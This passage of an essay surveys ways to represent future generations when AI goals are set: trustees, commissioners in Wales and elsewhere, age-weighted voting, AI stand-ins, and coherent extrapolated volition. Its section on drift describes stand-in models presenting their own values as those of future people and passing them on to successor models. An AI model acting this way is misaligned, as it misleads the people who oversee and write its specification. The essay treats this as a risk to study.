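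The mandate of Thompson's trustees may be too narrow. In the invented town whose AI system manages groundwater for a century, fast pumping could leave all later residents without water, even if they could still vote. The trustees could object only by arguing that an empty aquifer damages democracy, which seems too indirect. Yet Thompson thinks we can be confident that future people won't want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. A trustee for AI goals would probably also need to guard against a short list of physical harms.

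Thompson models his trustees on the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who defended the common people and could veto legislation. The trustees would stand outside ordinary politics and have a few specific powers, which he offers as "speculative gestures" rather than finished proposals. They could temporarily stop an action that seriously impairs future democratic capacity, but an independent court would have to review the challenge. They could require governments to report each year on gains and losses in democratic control. If officials failed in their duty, the trustees could make the government pay into a fund for repairing the democratic process. They could also periodically recommend a constitutional convention to loosen rules that earlier generations had fixed in place.

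Future citizens have not authorised any trustee and could not dismiss a bad one. Thompson accepts this, but thinks holding the job would itself discipline trustees. He cites studies in which people's attitudes and behaviour changed to fit a role. He also thinks trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much.

### Seats in the legislature

Other theorists have proposed seating representatives of the future among ordinary lawmakers. In 1996, Andrew Dobson suggested that members of groups committed to environmental sustainability should elect these representatives, acting as a proxy electorate. They would also keep their ordinary vote, so each would have two votes.

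Thompson objects to the unequal votes and to the choice of voters, since environmental groups disagree among themselves and don't cover everything future people will care about. He also objects to the number of seats. It can't be proportional to the population represented, so proposals usually pick a small number, typically two. On a town council with 20 ordinary members, two extra members who vote together affect the result only if the others split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9.

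Kristian Skagen Ekeli's 2005 alternative would give every citizen two votes, one for an ordinary representative and one for a special representative of the future. The special representatives would hold a suspensive veto, which can delay a law but not block it permanently, and this would give a small group much more influence. To stop parties from entering the same people in both contests, the state would decide which candidates really represent the future. Thompson thinks this sacrifices freedom of association to gain accountability. Ekeli later dropped the reserved seats, and in *Constitutional Experiments* (2009) he suggested that if a law threatened serious harm to later generations, a third of the ordinary members could postpone it until after an election or demand a referendum on it.

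Delaying a specification is probably more useful than delaying most laws. If later models inherit the text and nobody can easily undo it, people should object before training starts.

### Offices, assemblies and impact statements

A commissioner or ombudsman for future generations has no vote. They typically investigate complaints, advise public bodies and publish reports, so their influence depends on whether anyone has a duty to respond.

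*Longtermist Institutional Reform* proposes research institutions and archivists inside government, posterity impact assessments, futures assemblies, and legislative houses for future generations. Harris, in *Summary*, describes such a legislative house as an upper house and the more radical step. A futures assembly works much like the citizens' assemblies that Landemore supports, except that its members' job is to consider people not yet born.

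Thompson also prefers an assembly to an expert commission. Future people can't hold either to account, but experts are also unlike the citizens they represent. His main example is British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform. Its members, chosen more or less at random, became remarkably competent in a technical subject and looked beyond local concerns. Their proposal won about 58% of the vote in a 2005 referendum but failed because it needed 60%.

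In Thompson's version of a posterity impact statement, a government must justify any harm its action would do to the democratic capacities of later citizens. It must show that the action is necessary to carry out the will of present citizens, and that no less restrictive option would do so at reasonable cost. It then defends the statement before an independent authority, perhaps the trustees. Thompson expects most of the benefit to come earlier, when officials change their plans because they know they will face these questions.

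### Giving the young more weight

MacAskill (2019), in *Age-weighted voting*, argues that the future is so hard to predict that a plan made today to help people in a century may turn out to be useless. He would instead change the incentives of those who make decisions along the way. He compares this to nineteenth-century men who wanted to help women, and who did best by campaigning for women's right to vote. He would give young voters more voting power because they will live with the results of a decision for longer. In his example, voters aged 18 to 27 have six times the weight of those aged 68 and over, with the weight falling by one for each decade in between.

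Suppose 100 people vote on whether to fix an AI system's goals for thirty years. Forty are under 48, with 10 in the youngest age band and 15 in each of the next two. The other 60 are spread evenly over the three older bands. If everyone 48 or older votes yes and everyone younger votes no, the proposal passes by 60 to 40. With MacAskill's weights, it loses by 195 to 120.

Weighting votes by age can be fair over a lifetime, because everyone who lives long enough has each weight in turn. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, is still sceptical, because he regards "one man, one vote" as a natural point of agreement and thinks people could easily abuse unequal votes once a society had accepted them. The scheme also gives no votes to people who are not yet born, and a 20-year-old voter may care only about the next sixty years.

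Youth representation has the same limit, but it can work through courts as well as elections. *Protecting Future People's Future* (Alemanno, 2024) lists a lower voting age, proxy votes for parents, and a right for young people to bring cases on behalf of those who come later. In 2021, mostly young complainants persuaded Germany's Constitutional Court that the country's climate law was inadequate, and the government had until the end of 2022 to improve it. They could rely on a clause in the German constitution that gives the state a duty towards future generations. Alemanno reports that 81 constitutions mention future generations but only 28 impose duties on the state.

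### The same designs applied to an AI specification

Dobson, Ekeli, Thompson, and John and MacAskill designed these arrangements for governments. The powers in the table's middle column come from their proposals or from existing offices. The right-hand column illustrates how the powers might be used, based on the earlier example of the developer with a thirty-year specification.

| Design | Power | Illustration: effect on the specification |
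| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved seats | A vote, and in Ekeli's version a delaying veto | Delay adoption: the representatives hold the text back for a fixed period while others examine it |
| Commissioner or ombudsman | Investigation, advice and public reports | Force a review: the commissioner reads the draft, publishes objections and requires a written reply |
| Futures assembly | Recommendations from citizens chosen by lot | Propose text, such as a clause on who may reopen the goals and when |
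| Posterity impact statement | A duty to justify harm in advance | Force a review: the developer lists the clauses that would be hard to undo and defends each one |
| Upper house for future generations | A share in passing laws | Veto the text |
| Age-weighted voting | More voting power for the young | Change the result of a referendum on the text |
| Youth representation | Votes, seats or a right to sue | Force a review, if a court finds that the law requires one |

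A private developer could ignore all of these, even the upper house, unless a law or its own commitment bound it.

### Finding out what to ask for

A representative with real power would still need some idea of what to ask for. Baumann sees this as a central difficulty, because anyone can say their agenda is good for future generations and nobody can prove them wrong.

He describes a possible remedy from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Every year, people would answer a survey on whether particular decisions made ten, twenty or thirty years earlier had been mistakes. Traders would bet on the answers to future surveys, and the prices would give a forecast of what later people will think of today's choices. A commissioner could then cite a market forecast that people in 2046 will regret a clause in this year's specification.

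Baumann also considers giving every citizen a share that pays out in a hundred years. The payout would depend on how people alive then rate the conduct of earlier generations, on a scale from 0 to 10. The incentive would be weak unless the sums were large. At 3% interest, a pound payable in a hundred years is worth about five pence now, so if each point paid a pound, raising the expected rating by one point would add only about five pence to the price of a share.

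Both schemes measure approval, and present choices can shape what later people approve of. Baumann imagines a world that must commit permanently to either a Red or a Blue ideology. Whichever it chooses, later people will hold that ideology and approve of the choice. An AI system that talks to everyone for fifty years could create the same problem, since people who grew up with its values might well endorse them. Baumann suggests also measuring later people's well-being and whether they formed their judgments freely.

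### Israel, Hungary and Wales

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to lead it. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills in a dozen areas, including the environment, health, education and technology, but not defence or foreign affairs. He had no veto, but he could ask for reasonable time to prepare an opinion, which amounted to a threat of delay near the end of a busy session. Some members complained about the cost and about interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it repealed the law in 2010.

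Hungary gave its office stronger powers. Its parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the following year. Fülöp could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop, challenge official decisions in court and comment on bills. At the start of 2012, a new constitution turned the office into a deputy's post under a general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The deputy could still raise concerns and recommend action, but the general commissioner held most of the formal powers.

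The same constitution obliges the state and everyone in it to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that duty when it rejected a bill that would have let people drill wells without a permit. Although Hungary had weakened its representative for future generations, the stronger constitutional wording still had some effect because a court was willing to apply it.

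Both cases support Thompson's guess that weakness is the more likely failure. The politicians these offices obstructed also had the power to close or demote them. A developer that set up its own trustee for future people would have the same power over it unless someone outside the company controlled the trustee's appointment and budget.

Wales still has a separate commissioner for future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created the post, and the First Minister appoints its holder. According to the commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), the Act applies to 55 public bodies, which must set objectives that work towards seven well-being goals. The Act lets the commissioner advise these bodies, encourage good practice and promote awareness of their duties.

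The commissioner's strongest tool is a formal review under section 20 of the Act, such as *Section 20 Review* (2026) on Project Ynni. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow the review's recommendations, unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to or decides on another course. It must also publish its response. The commissioner can therefore make a public body explain its decision but can't overrule it, and has no such power over a private AI company.

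The office seems to have had some influence. In June 2021 the Welsh Government paused new road building. Sophie Howe, then the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2021), said the government had responded to recommendations she made the year before, but that is her office's own account, and ministers also had climate targets to meet. When the government exempted some schemes from the pause, Howe could only write and ask why. In *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales asks for explanation into road freeze exemptions* she insisted that ministers should not fund schemes that couldn't show they had followed the proper assessment process.

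The current commissioner, Derek Walker, made 46 recommendations to ministers in his 2025 report, and the Welsh Government (2026) responded to each. In a separate statement, it called the report "an essential accountability mechanism".

Walker's 2026 annual report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050, who thanks today's Wales for its bold choices. "You said Cymru Can," she says, using the name of Walker's own strategy, "And you made life better for me." This is a harmless way to make the future vivid, but because Ameerah is imaginary, she can't object to how Walker represents her.

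### The Welsh call for a pause on AI data centres

In November 2026 Walker used his position to call for a halt to approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards were in place. He also wanted decisions about them to comply with the 2015 Act (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). Most of the country's planned and operational data centres are in the south, largely between Bridgend and Newport, according to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*.

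The Welsh Government does not appear to have announced a pause by 4 December. On that day Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, reported that the charity CPRW backed Walker and wanted approvals to stop until the centres' combined environmental impact had been assessed.

Ministers had already taken over the decision on one large data centre project, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet (Shipton 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). They did so on or before 12 November, so they can't have been responding to Walker's call. In September, the Labour politician Andy Burnham had rejected a wider moratorium and argued that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

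Walker's call was about where companies may build AI infrastructure, not the goals of the models running on it. Still, it shows an official representative of future generations asking to delay a decision about AI. He could make the request public and attract allies, but he couldn't impose the delay.

### Asking people to play the part of future residents

Thompson's proposal assumes that a role can change the person who holds it. Future Design, a Japanese research programme led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, has tested a similar idea. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017) had groups of three choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen to share among themselves. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, while taking the smaller left them unchanged.

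If every group in this game takes the larger sum, the first five receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, or 9,000 yen in total. If every group takes the smaller sum, the first five receive a total of 13,500 yen. But each group decides only once, and it gets 900 yen less if it takes the smaller sum.

Among ordinary groups, 28% chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 60% of groups in which the researchers asked one of the three members to speak for the groups still to come. That is a large effect for such a small change, and the other two members could have outvoted the spokesperson.

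Representing later groups in the experiment was easier than representing future people in practice, because the later groups were other participants and everyone knew they would want more money. Nobody had to guess what people in 2076 will value, which is the hard part of writing a specification. Participants may also have inferred from the instruction to speak for later groups what the researchers hoped to see.

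The effect did not appear everywhere. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran versions of the game in Bangladesh. People in rural areas chose the sustainable option much more often than people in the capital, Dhaka, where adding an imagined future person made little difference. One spokesperson may not be enough when the rest of the group cares mainly about its own gain.

The researchers then gave every member the spokesperson's role. Each member imagined belonging to the next group, said what that group would ask of the present one, and then returned to their own position to vote. In Dhaka this worked better than having a single spokesperson.

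Future Design has also been used outside games. Alemanno cites a study by Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2019) of a planning exercise in the Japanese town of Yahaba. Some groups of residents planned for 2060 from the present, while others planned as if they were already living in that year. The two sets of groups had different priorities, and many of the measures in the joint plan they negotiated came from the groups speaking for 2060. The exercise was small, and nobody can yet check whether residents in 2060 will agree with the people who represented them.

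A developer could try the Dhaka version without a new law or office. For example, everyone with a vote on a specification could spend a day playing a resident of 2076, write down what that resident would ask for, and publish the list next to the final text. An AI model might play the resident instead, but then the drafters would only be listening, and the results from Dhaka suggest that taking on the role themselves matters.

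## The view that AI models can speak for absent people

Human proxies for future people are scarce. Wales has one commissioner for future generations, and a drafter who plays a resident of 2076 does so for only a day. An AI model could play this role at every meeting for very little money. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) calls this "AI Voice", meaning speech, text or video in which a generative model states the concerns of those who can't attend, such as future people or the natural environment.

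In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Scheuermann and Aristidou argue mainly against leaving absent people unrepresented. Organisers exclude some people through discrimination or for convenience, but even the most careful organiser can't invite people who don't exist yet, so short-term considerations tend to win. The case for using a model rather than a human advocate is weaker. A model can work through far more data than a person, compare several scenarios and present the results in a form that people in a meeting can follow. Scheuermann and Aristidou also trace exclusion to the biases and motives of the people who run a process. That is a reason to distrust an advocate those people appoint, but they would presumably also choose the model and write its instructions.

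AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* likewise suggests that AI proxies could represent children, animals and future generations in lawmaking. How much power would such a proxy have? Scheuermann and Aristidou separate the right to speak from the right to decide, which gives four roles:

| Role | Speaks | Decides | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitator | No | No | Draws up an agenda with time for absent parties' concerns |
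| Consultant | Yes | No | Advises on how a growing city would affect local ecosystems |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides conservation money between projects |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argues for threatened species on a wildlife board, and votes |

An AI model acting as a consultant could object to a clause in an AI specification, while one acting as a collaborator could help vote it down. Scheuermann and Aristidou are wary of the two roles with decision-making power, because they make it unclear who is morally and legally responsible. They want affected people and subject experts to choose which rights a model gets and to check its output. They also want developers to disclose the training data, and users to know enough about AI to question the results.

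### How to build a stand-in

Anyone building a model to speak for absent people must decide what it reads, whom it should play, when it speaks and who can correct it. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, describe one complete design for a student assembly on cutting a university's carbon emissions. They had watched students at an earlier assembly struggle to play assigned characters convincingly, so they gave the job to a model.

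Their software transcribed the discussion as it happened and sent the transcript to GPT-4o with a short description of the assembly. The model then did three things:

- It invented three people who were missing from the room but whom the decisions might affect. Each had a job, an income, political leanings and a life story, and at least one had to care little about sustainability.
- Writing as each person, it explained what they agreed with, what they disputed and what they thought the students had missed. The prompt told it not to be overly polite.
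- It wrote a question that the person might ask the assembly's experts.

The characters included university maintenance staff and owners of small local businesses. Their comments appeared only after half an hour of human discussion, when a facilitator clicked on one of the characters. No real business owner saw what the model wrote in their name. The transcript contained only the students' side of the conversation, so the model's information about running a shop came from its training.

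A stand-in for people in 2076 could work the same way, with population forecasts and climate projections added to the transcript. It would rely even more on the model's guesses, and no one could ask the people it represented to check them.

### Two trials with invented people

Nineteen students in four small groups used the Empty Chair for an hour. They rated it 6.16, apparently out of seven, for prompting discussion of missing perspectives, and 5.61 for usefulness. They rated its questions lower, at 5.42, and left most of them off their final lists because they were generic or repeated what the students had already written. The questions they kept were mostly about the cost of green policies for small businesses.

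The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. Their score rose from 4.84 before the assembly to 5.53 after the session, but they had spent much of the time in between talking to one another, and there was no comparison group. One delegate worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That concern seems right for the business owners, whom the university could have invited. It applies less to future people, although an organisation with a cheap AI stand-in might see less need to pay for a human commissioner.

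The European Commission's EU Policy Lab tried using AI to speak for people from the future. Its *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a workshop in May at which participants searched four backpacks supposedly left behind by young EU citizens of 2040, then talked to the owners, four AI characters named Zane, Rowan, Nova and Cypher. The designers had built the characters from a horizon-scanning exercise, which looks for early signs of political, technological and social change.

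Participants enjoyed the characters but sometimes found them irritating. The objects in the backpacks started the richest conversations because people could interpret them in different ways, while the characters' answers could seem too specific. Participants also pointed out that it is hard to design policies for people whose values nobody knows. The Policy Lab published no participant numbers or ratings, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it points to a real weakness in the characters. Giving a fluent character a name and a biography makes one possible future seem like the actual one.

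### Agents for people who can answer back

An AI agent can also speak for a living person who is busy. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* on a public website that works this way and was partly inspired by the Habermas Machine. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then joins debates on a schedule, writes an opinion for the user, proposes joint statements and ranks those proposed by others. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

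Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. A correction usually changes what the agent does next but doesn't fix what it has already said in similar debates. So the check on these agents is weak even when the people they represent are alive and able to correct them.

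Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran a more controlled test, published in November. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between four priorities on AI safety topics, such as privacy. Each person went through three processes in random order:

- speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents that played other people
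- giving an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them in such a discussion
- giving an interview to a single model, which wrote the budget alone.

In questionnaires after each process, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. When participants rated all three side by side, they gave 7.6 out of 10 to speaking for themselves, 6.9 to the agent and 6.1 to the single model, so the agent closed only a little over half the gap on that measure. Nobody in the study deliberated with another human. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs "was steamrolled".

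Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations between agents representing simulated people, to see what gave an agent influence. They scored how close the group's budget came to the one each simulated person wanted. To get the score, they added up the differences, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. For example, someone who wanted to split the budget between four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, but got 25 for each, would score 80. Agents did better if their instructions made them wordier, less cooperative or more explicit about numbers, and if they spoke later in the round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

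A living user can notice that their AI agent is too timid and rewrite its instructions. But the organiser would write the instructions for an agent that represents future people, and could weaken their case just by asking the agent to be brief and polite.

### How accurate the agents are

Researchers can ask a living person and the AI model representing them the same question. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which reports 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and asked it to respond as that person.

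Accuracy was measured as one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a one-point miss on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The model scored 0.748 when given full profiles, only slightly more than the 0.746 it scored when given just 14 demographic facts about each person. Random answers scored 0.629. Using the full profiles made the model somewhat better at telling people apart, but the correlation between a person's answers and the model's was still only about 0.20.

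Peng and colleagues also discuss an earlier, more encouraging study, in which models given two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people predicted their answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. The survey was well known, so the models may have seen material about it in training. Better methods may well narrow the gap between the two results, but builders can't tune for individual accuracy alone, because prompt changes that improve it can make the spread of opinion across a group less realistic (*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, 2026).

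Low and colleagues take a demanding standard from *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), under which the group should reach the same outcome with the agent as it would have with the person. Researchers can test this for a living user by running the discussion both ways. They can't test it for somebody born in 2050, at least not before developers have trained models on the specification. The paper also proposes its agents for simulating policy decisions, not for replacing people who can be held accountable.

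### Caricature

A model given only a person's group tends to produce a stereotype of that group. Peng and colleagues found stereotyping even when the model had 500 answers to work from, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) warns that broad demographic categories make caricature more likely. That warning applies to "a person living in 2076", which is an extremely broad category.

The best evidence on whether AI models can speak for people of another time comes from tests on the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s, using 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. An AI judge compared the models' answers with real passages and with plausible wrong ones. On tasks that required original writing, the best model scored 71.7 on a scale where a real passage averages 90. Recent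 models imitate the style of a period well, and a separate program usually dates GPT-6 Astra's imitations to within about four years of the target. But the models exaggerate whatever now seems odd about the period, making women too pious and having characters say "thee" where nobody would have.

Supporters can reply that models are improving fast. The same score was 26 for GPT-4o in 2024 and 44 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Models also use the context they are given, since GPT-5.4's score fell from 68 to 54 when the researchers told it the wrong time and place. But these models could learn from a huge amount of nineteenth-century writing, and no writing from 2076 exists yet.

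The delegate who criticised the Empty Chair suggested dropping the characters and having the tool list points that the discussion had missed. For future people this looks like the better design, because a point such as "nobody has asked who could reopen this clause in 2060" involves no claim about what anyone in 2060 is like. A list would be less vivid, though, and other delegates said the life stories made the concerns feel real.

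### Drift towards the model's own opinions

A stand-in can also err more consistently, by presenting the model's views as someone else's. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after interviews, where 1 means identical. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, however. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

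Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested the case closest to speaking for the future. They had four models vote on public policies for 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes or a no would serve the person. In one version it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores like this:

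U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and α is a discount factor, so a low α makes later periods count for less. Suppose yes scores 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 80, while no scores 60, 58, 55, 50, 45 and 40. If α is 1, yes wins by 345 to 308. If α is 0.5, no wins by about 113 to 89. The win for yes therefore depends on the model's predictions for years 15 to 30, which are the hardest to check.

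On contested policies, taking the long view moved the votes towards the position the model gave when it wasn't role-playing anyone. The share of votes matching that position rose from 57% to 72% with Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% with GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues also see a benefit. On issues where experts largely agree, trustee votes moved towards the experts' view, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But every model already agreed with the experts on those policies, so the shift could reflect either good judgment or the same pull towards the model's opinions. The models are now old and the voters were fictional, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

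The problem is worse when a model stands in for future people, because they have stated no wishes to guide it. Its account of "what people in 2076 need" may reflect little more than the values the model already has. A partial remedy is to publish the model's own answer beside the one it gives for future people, since the stand-in adds nothing if the two always match.

### Models that help to set their successors' goals

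Drift matters more if the stand-in is helping to write an AI specification. Suppose a model speaks for future people and its own values influence what it says. Developers train the next model on the resulting text, and that model speaks for future people in the next revision. The values of one generation of models could persist this way while everyone believes they came from future people. Parts of this loop already exist. Claude models wrote first-draft text for their own constitution, and in the pluralistic agents study, AI models interviewed people, argued for them and wrote the resulting AI policy.

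How much harm this loop does depends on how much of each specification comes from living people. Suppose a stand-in only repeats its model's values, and living people supply the rest. If the stand-in has 30% of the weight, the first model's values make up 30% of the next specification, 9% of the one after, and less than 3% of the third. If it has 90%, they still make up 59% of the fifth. Real influence doesn't divide so neatly, but the example suggests that the loop does little harm while living people contribute most of the content, which is a good reason to let stand-ins speak but not vote.

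Habermolt gives some reason to doubt another common-sense reply, which is to use models from several developers so that no model speaks for its own successor. Agents that users ran on outside systems, probably with a wider mix of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another as the site's own agents did. Mixing models also does not solve Baumann's Red and Blue problem, since a stand-in's prediction that later people will approve of a system may come true only because developers acted on it.

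### What could validate a stand-in

People in 2076 can't tell us today whether a model speaks for them accurately, but researchers could test the method on the past. They could pick a past date, give a model only what was known then, have it speak for people several decades later, and compare its answers with what those people said.

No study has quite done this, but two have tried shorter forecasts. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) had models predict how 51 groups of Americans and Chinese, such as young women with high incomes, answered the World Values Survey in 2017 and 2018. They gave the models each group's answers from about six years earlier. The best versions scored around 80%, while the same models scored 50 to 60% without that history or any extra training.

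These scores probably overstate the models' ability. The models came out years after the survey, so their training data may have included the results. The best versions also received news events from the years in between, which a real forecaster would not have. The main results don't compare the models with the simplest alternative, a forecast that every group will repeat its last answer. Most groups change slowly, so that forecast might do quite well.

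In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) gave models people's earlier answers from a study that has followed the same Americans since 1986, and had the models predict each person's answers from 2019. The best model got 65% right, and the researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power for training. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because they tested models without the reasoning training that the strongest systems now have. They also found that gains in general ability carry over only weakly to simulating opinion in Pakistan and Myanmar, probably because the training data contains little about those places.

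A convincing test would need a model with no knowledge of anything after the starting date, such as one trained only on historical text. The test would have to cover decades and include questions that nobody was asking at the start. The model would have to predict later views more accurately than forecasts that assume no change or simply extend existing trends, and reproduce the disagreements among later people as well as their average view. Even then, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, surviving texts over-represent literate and well-connected people, so a model could pass by predicting the opinions of the next generation's elite.

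Developers could also begin a slower test now. Each time a stand-in contributes to a specification, they could record its predictions of what people will think of particular clauses in five, ten and twenty years. Later surveys would show how accurate those predictions were. For a system meant to run for fifty years, the first results would arrive early enough to decide whether to keep consulting the stand-in.

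## The view that a system should infer what people would come to want

Supporters of extrapolation want an AI system to work out what people would want if they knew more or had reflected for longer, and to aim at that instead of what people say they want today. This is harder than predicting future opinions, but a stand-in for future people that predicted the opinions of 2076 perfectly would also repeat any mistakes people were making then.

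The main argument for this view is based on moral progress. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asks readers to imagine the Romans fixing their morals in place 2,000 years ago. Most Romans accepted slavery, so a system that followed Roman opinion might still be enforcing it. There is no obvious reason to think the present generation is the first without errors of this size. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, guesses that later people may regard some current customs as crimes, including keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

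Almost everyone in a society can share a mistake, so consulting more people doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary training has the same weakness, because the comparisons people make for a reward model contain the moral blind spots of their time, as Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProgressGym*. They worry that the trained models then strengthen those blind spots in users.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, also rejects the idea that the makers could write down better morals than the public's. He thinks a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe, but that it should then hand the future to a process that leaves room for moral growth, without locking in the opinions of any company, government or nation. He doesn't want his own opinions locked in either, and guesses that extrapolating only his values would lead to a decision to extrapolate everyone's. He is reassured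 that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values. This isn't much protection, since whoever builds the system may not be one of them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares worked, made the best-known proposal of this kind. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, while giving him box B would respect his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

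Yudkowsky wants an AI system to do this for everyone alive, after imagining them changed in four ways:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
- They think faster, or for longer, and so notice better ways of getting what they want.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says this would protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. The system would leave this wish out of his volition.
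- They have grown up further together. The system models people arguing with and influencing one another, because nobody forms their views alone.

In principle, the system would model each mind in detail, add knowledge, let the modelled person think for a year, and see what they believed after fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky says he is describing what he wants, not how to build it.

Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable. It has spread if the person might plausibly end up with any of several views, and muddle if the person's wishes contradict one another. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At long distance, they would find their own volition incomprehensible.

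People's extrapolated wishes will sometimes conflict. The system acts only where they cohere, which depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, he thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it.

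The system leaves options open where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree they don't want a rogue AI system to destroy them, but people may never agree on pizza toppings. The system should therefore prevent the destruction and not interfere with the toppings. If the whole extrapolation turns out too chaotic, the system should stop safely and visibly instead of guessing.

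Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it, and left both versions in the text. He decided the rules on coherence were guesses about how a good future might run. In his revised view, the starting procedure only had to determine what humanity would want to replace it with, which could be another extrapolation, a legislature or a constitution. This makes the proposal more like a constitutional convention with hypothetical delegates than a permanent government. In the later account, he considers the proposal far too difficult for a first advanced AI system, which he thinks should do limited tasks.

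### Why future people get no seat of their own

The extrapolation starts only from people alive when it runs. Yudkowsky cares a great deal about later generations, whom he expects to number in the trillions or more. But he thinks the living "carry the seed complexity" from which later people and their values will grow, and that the living have the right to make some of the key decisions.

He also expects the extrapolation to take account of the future without anyone separately representing it. If people would predictably come to regret a choice, their volition already counts against it. Arbital explains that the system shouldn't simply forecast a later civilisation's opinions and obey them, because the system's own actions would shape those opinions and people might have damaged their own minds by then.

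Another reason to start with only living people is that the group can grow later, whereas a group that programmers include at the start might be hard to remove. Yudkowsky would let extrapolated humanity decide whether to give chimpanzees a say in the next round, and the same reasoning could admit future people. The last reason is political, because "everyone alive" is a simple line that people could agree on without fighting, and the dead, for example, can't withdraw their support if the programmers leave them out.

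That last reason is troubling because it excludes people for being unable to object, and that inability is why people wanted proxies for future generations. Arbital is also inconsistent here. Infants and uncontacted tribes can't object either, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will be present in the future that the system shapes, which is also true of people born later. A commenter on the page argues that none of the possible starting groups is an obvious point of agreement, and imagines a woman with many children who wants future generations to be given weight.

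### Hibbard's modelled valuations

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, used a more mathematical approach to reach a related design. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), first released in 2014, argues that people can't adequately describe their values in any set of rules, so an AI system should learn them statistically. The system first learns a model of the world, including the people in it. The modelled people then assign values to possible future histories, and the system tries to bring about a history they value highly.

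As in a vote, many people's judgments count. But nobody casts a ballot, the options are whole histories that no voter could read through, and the scores record how much people care as well as which option they prefer. Suppose three modelled people score two histories out of 100:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Sum of square roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
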